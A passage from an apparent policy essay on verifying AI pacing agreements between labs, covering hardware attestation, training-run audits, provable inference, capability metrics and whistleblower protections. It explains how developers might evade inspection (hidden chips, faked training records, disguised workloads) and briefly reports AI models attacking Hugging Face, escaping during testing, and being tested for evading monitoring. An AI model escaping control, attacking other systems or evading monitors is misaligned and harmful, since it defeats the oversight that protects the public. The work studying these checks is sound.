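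Another approach needs no trusted chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection that carries all data between a data centre's computers and the outside world. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, both sides need to trust only simple analogue components that they can inspect. Everything else depends on repeating computations and cross-checking the results. This takes more work than reading a certificate, but a rival would find the evidence easier to believe.

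### Checking a training run

Even perfect attestation of one machine wouldn't reveal much about a training run that used thousands of chips for months. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors might check one. (Chinchilla was a language model built by DeepMind.)

Each chip would pause briefly at random moments and copy the part of the model in its memory to the developer's storage. It would also compute a hash of the copy and keep the hash where the developer couldn't alter it. The timing has to be random because a developer that could predict a snapshot could swap in a harmless model just beforehand.

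The developer would then hand over a record of the training run that produced each snapshot, including the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the model saved during training. An inspector would pick some pairs of consecutive copies, repeat the training steps from the earlier copy, and check whether the result came close to the later one. It wouldn't match exactly, because tiny differences in how hardware does arithmetic build up. All this would happen on neutral computers like those Harack and colleagues later proposed, so the inspector wouldn't see the data.

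Repeating a sample takes much less computation than repeating the run. If a developer had faked 5% of a record's 1,000 segments, a random sample of 60 would include at least one fake about 95% of the time, and the inspector would repeat only 6% of the work.

Inspectors can sample chips in the same way. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips, and 1% of them took part in a forbidden run. The chance that 300 random checks all miss those chips is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. 300 checks would work almost equally well if the developer owned a million chips, because the odds depend almost entirely on the share of chips used in the run. If that share were 0.1%, 300 checks would succeed only 26% of the time, and the inspectors would need about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

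This assumes that every offending chip contains evidence. Shavit's chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 5% of them would take none in a month. That lowers the 95% only to 94%.

A far bigger problem is that inspections miss undeclared chips. If the developer keeps another 1,000 chips in a warehouse and leaves them off the list, inspectors could examine all 100,000 declared chips and still not find a run on the hidden ones. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory, which is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced ones in 2023. But manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of these chips by then, many without the necessary security features.

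The table gives some of Shavit's estimates of how many chips inspectors would have to check each year. The estimates assume H100 chips and a 90% chance of catching, within a month, a run that used at least twice the permitted number of operations (single arithmetic steps).

| Limit on one training run | Checks a year among 100,000 chips | Checks a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ operations (about GPT-3's size) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
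| 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations | 60 | 6,020 |

A manageable number of inspectors could police the largest training runs. Shavit calculates that, with chips three times as fast, policing runs of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Shavit acknowledges that nobody knew how to stop a determined developer from faking the training record. Researchers had already fooled an earlier version of the method, and a developer with the true record and plenty of computing power would be harder to catch than the forgers in those studies. A promising defence is to make the developer commit to its data and settings before training starts. At that point it can't know what the snapshots will look like, so it can't prepare a false record that leads to them.

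This defence works badly for some kinds of reinforcement learning because the model generates much of its training material as it goes, so nobody can list the data in advance. Reinforcement learning has contributed far more to AI progress since Shavit wrote in 2023, so this gap is now more serious.

Sensors outside the chip might help catch training that a developer passes off as something else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a coil around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or answering queries. A program that had learned to recognize permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When Kimpson hid training by alternating it with permitted work, the program detected all 188 episodes, typically within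 three seconds.

The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 10,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour, so they would have to treat an alarm as a reason to look further rather than as proof. A developer could also secretly train a model while the program is learning what permitted work looks like. The program could then miss the same kind of training later, with no sign that anything is wrong.

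### Secret models and secret tests

Developers want to keep their models secret from auditors, who in turn want to keep their test questions secret so that developers can't train models to pass them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to run an audit that keeps both the model and the questions secret.

One audit method that researchers have tried uses a sealed section of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The sealed section first attests to the developer and the auditor which software it is running. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the sealed section can open them. It runs the test and publishes the score, signed together with hashes of the model and the test. Customers can later ask for an attestation that the model answering them has the same hash as the one that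 passed.

The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud and used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to fit. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test inside the sealed section and 52.6% on a similar machine without the seal, so sealing made little difference to its accuracy. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with 12 cents on the GPU, and took about 110 times as long. Using ordinary processors instead of the GPU multiplied the cost by 21.7, and sealing slightly more than doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in security to cut the total to about five times the normal cost, which a company could easily afford for an occasional test. But a frontier model needs many GPUs, and when they wrote, GPUs of this kind couldn't yet work together on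 one sealed model.

Both sides also had to trust Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. They could repeat the audit on sealed hardware from several manufacturers, which would make the results harder to fake but the model more likely to leak. Suppose each of three systems has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. A cheat could fake all three results only if all three systems were compromised, and the chance of that is about 0.01%. But the model could leak if any one of them was compromised, and the chance of that rises from 5% with one system to 14% with three. A developer worried about theft might reasonably prefer a single system.

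### Proving which model gave an answer

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware that runs the model. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for provable inference (inference means running a finished model to get answers). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a company could commit to a particular model and then prove that each answer came from it. A competitor would want to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), but the proof reveals nothing about them.

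The company first publishes a short fingerprint of the weights. For each answer, it then produces a proof that those weights give that answer to the question asked. Proofs of this general kind encode the calculation so that one wrong step would spoil much of the encoded version. The checker therefore needs to examine only a few places, chosen in a way the company can't control.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports measured performance on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. A single H100 could prove about 110 tokens a second. Each proof was 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in 17 seconds. This is a big advance. As recently as March, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir, 2026) said that existing systems could take hundreds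 of seconds per query for models with only billions of parameters.

Proving which model produced an answer still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing it. A company could keep the extra GPU time to 5% by proving one answer in every 1,900. Someone else would have to choose which answers to check, after the company had given them. Over a million answers, that would mean about 526 proofs. If the company had secretly used a different model for 1% of the answers, its chance of avoiding detection would be 0.99⁵²⁶, or about 0.5%.

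FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens at a time, though, and an AI agent doing research reads and writes far more than that. A proof that one model gave an answer also can't show that the company wasn't training another model on other computers. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for the rest of the company's computing power.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, argues that inspectors can enforce a complete pause on training if they can confirm that chips are only running permitted models. Pacing would require checking that training stays within agreed limits, which is harder but lets some training continue.

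Pacing also has to cover some inference. Using a finished model to write code for its successor is inference, so a check that looked only for training would miss the activity that worries Amodei most. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests using software to scan all model inputs and outputs for forbidden research. Companies already scan for other kinds of misuse, so scanning for AI research too would be fairly easy. Proving to an inspector that the scanner checked everything would be much harder. Attestation could help by showing that the scanner was included in the software on each declared machine.

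### When a frontier model needs less computing power

Many of these checks assume that a dangerous model needs an enormous training run. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some reasons to doubt this assumption in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders had assumed they took much more computation.

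backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A reply makes the fair point that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

Inspectors could account for 99% of a large developer's computing and still miss enough to train a frontier model. An H100 can perform about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day at its peak, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. If a developer owns the equivalent of a million H100s, the 1% that inspectors miss over a year is equivalent to 10,000 chips running all year, enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

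Legal thresholds have a similar problem. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 may fall below its threshold. Lowering the threshold would mean more inspections. In Shavit's table, cutting the threshold from 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations raises the number of inspections about 13-fold.

Counting computing power is still worthwhile. Kaplan himself calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to try out ideas as well as to train the final model. An agreement could therefore limit the total computing power a company uses for research instead of the size of any one run. Inspectors would then have to distinguish research from serving customers, and could use workload checks such as Kimpson's to do so.

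### Measuring the model instead

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its loss is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

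Unlike a count of operations, the loss falls when a company finds a better pretraining algorithm. It also seems to reflect the recent acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of test data.

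Kaplan mainly objects that pretraining loss can't measure what a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
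| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also describes two other objections from Kaplan. A developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning contributed to some recent incidents.

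He would keep tracking loss but add a measure of what the finished model can do, such as the index behind these scores. He would also test whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would confirm the results for models that outsiders can't use.

An attestable audit would suit the first of these measures well, because it could run the benchmarks on a secret model and publish only a single score. But it couldn't show that the score reflected the model's full ability, and the test of evading monitoring has the same weakness. No chip or proof can establish how AI affects research speed, since even METR's estimate for Anthropic depended heavily on statistical assumptions.

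Kaplan would combine his measures with the waiting period that Amodei favours, and attestation could check a waiting period quite well. When Anthropic finished training a model, it would publish the model's hash, and its researchers' machines would regularly attest which models they were running. If a machine was running a model whose hash had been published less than 14 days earlier, or never published, that would reveal a violation. Any further training changes the hash and restarts the waiting period, so the company couldn't pass off an improved model as an older one. Even a small safety fix would restart the waiting period, so the agreement would need exceptions and someone to judge them.

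### A demonstration between two rivals

*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. Most published results come from researchers testing their own designs, often on one chip or a small model. Anthropic and OpenAI could learn much more by trying to cheat each other in tests of these tools.

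Each company would set aside 1,000 chips for four weeks and let the other install its checks. A random draw each morning would decide whether the host's engineers broke the rules that day, with cheating on 14 of the 28 days. The engineers would know how the checks worked and have full physical access to the machines. They might train a model while claiming to serve customers, run a model whose hash they hadn't published, or hand over a false training record. The cheating should include reinforcement learning, where Shavit's method is weakest. Each evening the visiting company would say whether it thought the host had cheated.

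If the visitors caught all 14 violations, that would be good evidence that their detection rate is higher than the 80% assumed in the worked example, because at 80% they would catch all 14 only about 4% of the time. They should also make no more than one false accusation on the honest days, because an agreement wouldn't last long if the companies kept wrongly accusing each other.

The checks would also have to protect the host's secrets. After the four weeks, the visitors' best researchers would receive everything that had left the host's building and try to work out which of four training methods the host had used in each of 20 runs. Guessing would give them about five right answers. If they got 12, the checks would be leaking information about the training methods, which the host most wanted to protect.

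The two companies shouldn't evaluate their own work. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for a funded team of attackers that controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Such a team could hold the list of coin tosses and choose some of the attacks. It should also measure how much the checks slow the host's ordinary work, since a company might accept a 1% slowdown but would probably resist one of 20%.

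Each company could also hide a few hundred undeclared chips before the test began. Attestation, proofs and current sensors on the declared machines would not reveal them. The visitors would have to find them through purchase records, electricity bills or an employee willing to talk.

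## Whether insiders can and will report broken commitments

An engineer who helped install a thousand undeclared chips would know about them without sensor data or electricity bills. Staff also know which records an evaluator should request. In the earlier example, a developer that could withdraw an awkward question from its evaluators half the time faced only a 36% chance of detection, so it did better by racing. If its own staff would independently report 40% of violations, the chance of detection would rise to about 62% and the expected penalty to 6.2. Pacing would then make sense if the developer were about 90% sure that its rival would pace too.

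Leaders who rely on personal trust need insiders too. If two chief executives agree over dinner to delay their next models and one quietly breaks the agreement, the other may find out only from one of the rival's employees. But employees can't report a broken promise they never knew about. A leader who wants rivals to believe him should therefore tell his staff what he has promised and give them a whistleblower channel, a protected route for reporting dangers or broken commitments.

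### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. If they refused, they risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he was risking at nearly $2 million.

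After Vox published the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. But the threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out. A rival who heard no complaints from former staff in 2023 couldn't have known whether they had none or were afraid to voice them. Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people inside OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI.

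In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which Burga (2024) covered in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism, to create an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

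### The warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Neither company immediately responded to Huamani's request for comment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there vested. He still held equity in OpenAI.

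Coxon's sincerity is easier to believe because he gave up the equity, but he didn't report a broken commitment. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared it would. He also disclosed that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private, which was more useful for a rival to know.

Three weeks later, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. They warned that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed.

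These two employees were able to write to the people in charge, who had a release date to meet. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. It also cites employees who said that Brockman and the head of security made most of the everyday security decisions, while Altman was not deeply involved. If they are right, a rival with questions about security that spring should have asked Brockman or the head of security rather than Altman.

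On 1 October, two days after Brockman signed the White House accord, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had done wrong. Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, says the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Jasmine Wang says it fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get IT to disconnect it.

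OpenAI denies retaliating. It told NPR that all three fired employees had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). An internal memo said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion piece, treats the firings as proof that OpenAI polices its safety staff rather than itself. That goes further than the public evidence. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, the next contact person will probably be more guarded with METR. The job requires sharing sensitive information every day, so an employer that wants to get rid of the contact person can nearly always find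 a plausible breach. A written list of what the contact person may share would protect both that person and the company.

The case is also a reason to doubt that friendships between companies will sustain an agreement. By Koch's account, Balesni had worked with OpenAI's executives and board to broker a commitment among several companies to keep AI models' reasoning understandable to humans. OpenAI says it stands by its safety commitments, but the other companies have lost the person who negotiated with them.

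David Robinson then resigned on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He wanted AI companies to work as carefully as nuclear plants, and he blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

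### Leaving or staying

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an appeal to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He writes that for a long time he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. If he could fool himself for years as a university professor, someone with a large equity stake presumably can too.

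However, verification becomes harder when people who care about safety leave. For example, suppose a team of 100 includes 20 people who care a great deal about safety. Each of them has a 5% chance of reporting a given violation, and each of the other 80 has a 0.5% chance. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is about 76%. If the 20 leave and are replaced by people like the other 80, it falls to about 39%. Those who left can describe what they saw, but they won't know whether the company starts a training run early next March.

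Employees can stay and speak publicly, at least at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. Benton (2026) describes another option in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He left in late August to join METR, where he can use his knowledge of how a developer works. METR has few staff, so this option is better suited to a handful of people than to hundreds.

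Bengio's advice makes most sense for people who have already warned their managers and been ignored, or who can no longer tell whether they are making excuses. An engineer who would notice a broken promise and report it is probably more useful where she is.

### What the law covers

Whether an insider reports a broken commitment may depend on what she expects to happen to her afterwards. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some AI employees since January 2026. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. In the US Senate, Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

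| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | A bill |
| Who is covered? | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and shareholders | Employees; a version attached to the defence bill adds contractors |
| Which dangers count? | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A breach of the Act, including one that is very likely to happen | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, or a violation of federal law |
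| Who may receive a report? | California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act on it | The employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public | Federal officials, Congress or the employer |
| What follows retaliation? | Court orders and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

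SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and pass reports to directors and officers every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The definition of a covered employee is narrow. Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people it protects. This is a particular problem for pacing, because the people who know when a training run begins are often infrastructure engineers with no formal responsibility for safety. California's general whistleblower law protects them only if they report a violation of law.

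In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online tool that lets insiders report breaches of the AI Act anonymously and then exchange messages with officials. An employee in San Francisco can use it, but European law probably wouldn't protect her if her American employer fired her for reporting. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

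In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither the amendment nor the original bill had become law by late August. A bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January must start again in the next one.

### When a danger breaks no law

Sayidali and colleagues consider an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's model might escape during cybersecurity testing and told the government. They think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected her. Most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also covers reports of dangers, but only those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The break-in at another company that she would have warned about fell far short of that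 threshold.

A broken pacing promise is even harder to bring under these laws. If a chief executive tells a rival that he will wait 60 days and then waits 20, he has probably broken no law, and his staff may not be able to point to any specific danger. Even Grassley's bill might not protect an employee who reported the broken promise.

SB 53 offers a partial workaround. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote the 60-day wait into its framework, breaking that commitment would violate state law, and any employee could report the violation to the attorney general with legal protection. The company could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Leaders who want their promises to be reportable can add them to the framework now, without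 waiting for Congress.

Embedded evaluators are in a weaker position than employees. SB 53 doesn't cover METR's staff at Anthropic because they are not Anthropic's employees. The defence bill's protection for contractors might not cover them either, since METR takes no payment from the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, is a useful precedent. It protects whistleblowers at public companies, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covers the employees of those companies' contractors. A law for AI could simply name evaluators among the people it protects. They most need protection against losing their access.

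### What the companies promise, and what people use

When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded the main developers in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the scandal over its exit terms. Under the policy, employees can report anonymously through a hotline and may go to government agencies.

Anthropic addressed broken commitments more specifically in its 2024 scaling policy, promising staff an anonymous way to report violations of the policy and ruling out agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public. That July, it had admitted that some of its earlier exit agreements restricted criticism, and said it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns. Under xAI's 2025 risk framework, staff could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, but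 this would not cover most broken commitments. Google and Meta have relied on general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation.

OpenAI's policy was therefore the easiest for outsiders to read, but OpenAI executives dismissed the two employees' emails. A published policy is worth having, but a rival can't learn from it how managers will react to bad news.

None of the best-known disclosures of 2026 appears to have gone through California's attorney general or the EU's tool. Coxon and Robinson published their own warnings, and the two OpenAI employees' emails reached the public through journalists. Parekh recounts that in November more than two dozen people told Axios about a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether their best models were too dangerous to release. SB 53 protects none of these disclosures, because it doesn't cover talking to the press. People may be using the official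 channels in secret, as those channels are meant to allow.

Outsiders exposed some of the incidents. Koch points out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced a breach, and that outside investigators found at least one other incident that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found a similar mixture in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), which studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that someone other than the company's management exposed, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10%, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%, and the media and other regulators about 13% each.

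In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. The researchers were surprised that anyone came forward. Money seems to be part of the reason some did. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

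These percentages cover only detected frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected, so a rival shouldn't take silence as strong evidence that a company is keeping its commitments.

The SEC began its own reward programme in 2011. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, and by September 2024 it had awarded over $2.2 billion to 444 people. In the 2024 financial year, it paid $255 million to 47 of them. It received almost 25,000 tips that year, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

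Copying this for AI would require much larger fines. Even 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty is $300,000, a small fraction of what Kokotajlo put at risk. Stock market listings may help more. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, an employee who shows that it lied to investors about its safety commitments could qualify for an SEC award and protection under Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Shares, secrets and mistakes

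A listing would also give staff more reason to keep quiet. Someone with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if her report cut the price by 10%, even if nobody retaliated. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016) that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances, and that misreporting companies that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower. Coxon could speak freely about Anthropic partly because he owned no shares in the company.

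Anonymity is hard to keep in a field this small. If only eight people knew that a training run had started early, the company can narrow the source of an anonymous report to those eight. Those employees may also expect to apply for jobs at other frontier developers, where managers know their current managers.

Secrecy rules are another obstacle. Federal law lets employees, contractors and consultants disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who sends the attorney general a training schedule to prove that her company broke an informal promise may expose herself to a lawsuit.

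Some reports will also be wrong, often because an honest employee has seen only part of what happened. Suppose a company breaks its promise in 10% of quarters and staff report 60% of those breaches, but they also mistakenly report a breach in 5% of the quarters when it keeps its promise. A report then has about a 57% chance of being right. A rival that resumed racing after every report would often punish a company that had done nothing wrong, so evaluators should check the logs before the rival responds.

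### A record worth trusting

From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports received from AI employees, without identifying anyone. A total of zero could mean that the companies are behaving well, or that their staff are afraid to report or don't know the channel exists.

A high number of internal reports might be a better sign than it looks. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), found that American companies whose staff used their internal hotlines more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Each developer could publish how many reports it received, how many an outside evaluator confirmed, how long reports took to reach independent directors and what the company changed as a result. Such a record would have shown that the two emails warning OpenAI's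 executives led to no changes.

What happens to the people who report matters as much. An evaluator could confidentially compare their pay, promotions and departures over the next two years with those of colleagues in similar jobs. If a third of them had left, compared with a tenth of their colleagues, the evaluator could see that the reporting channel was dangerous to use without settling whether each dismissal was retaliation.

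The independent directors could also test the channel by having a trusted engineer start ten small training runs before the agreed date and seeing which ones staff reported. Only the directors and an evaluator would know that the breaches were staged. If staff normally reported only half of the breaches they noticed, the chance that they would report nine or more of the ten would be about 1%. The directors would have to tell everyone about the test afterwards, and the company would have to thank the people who had reported the engineer.
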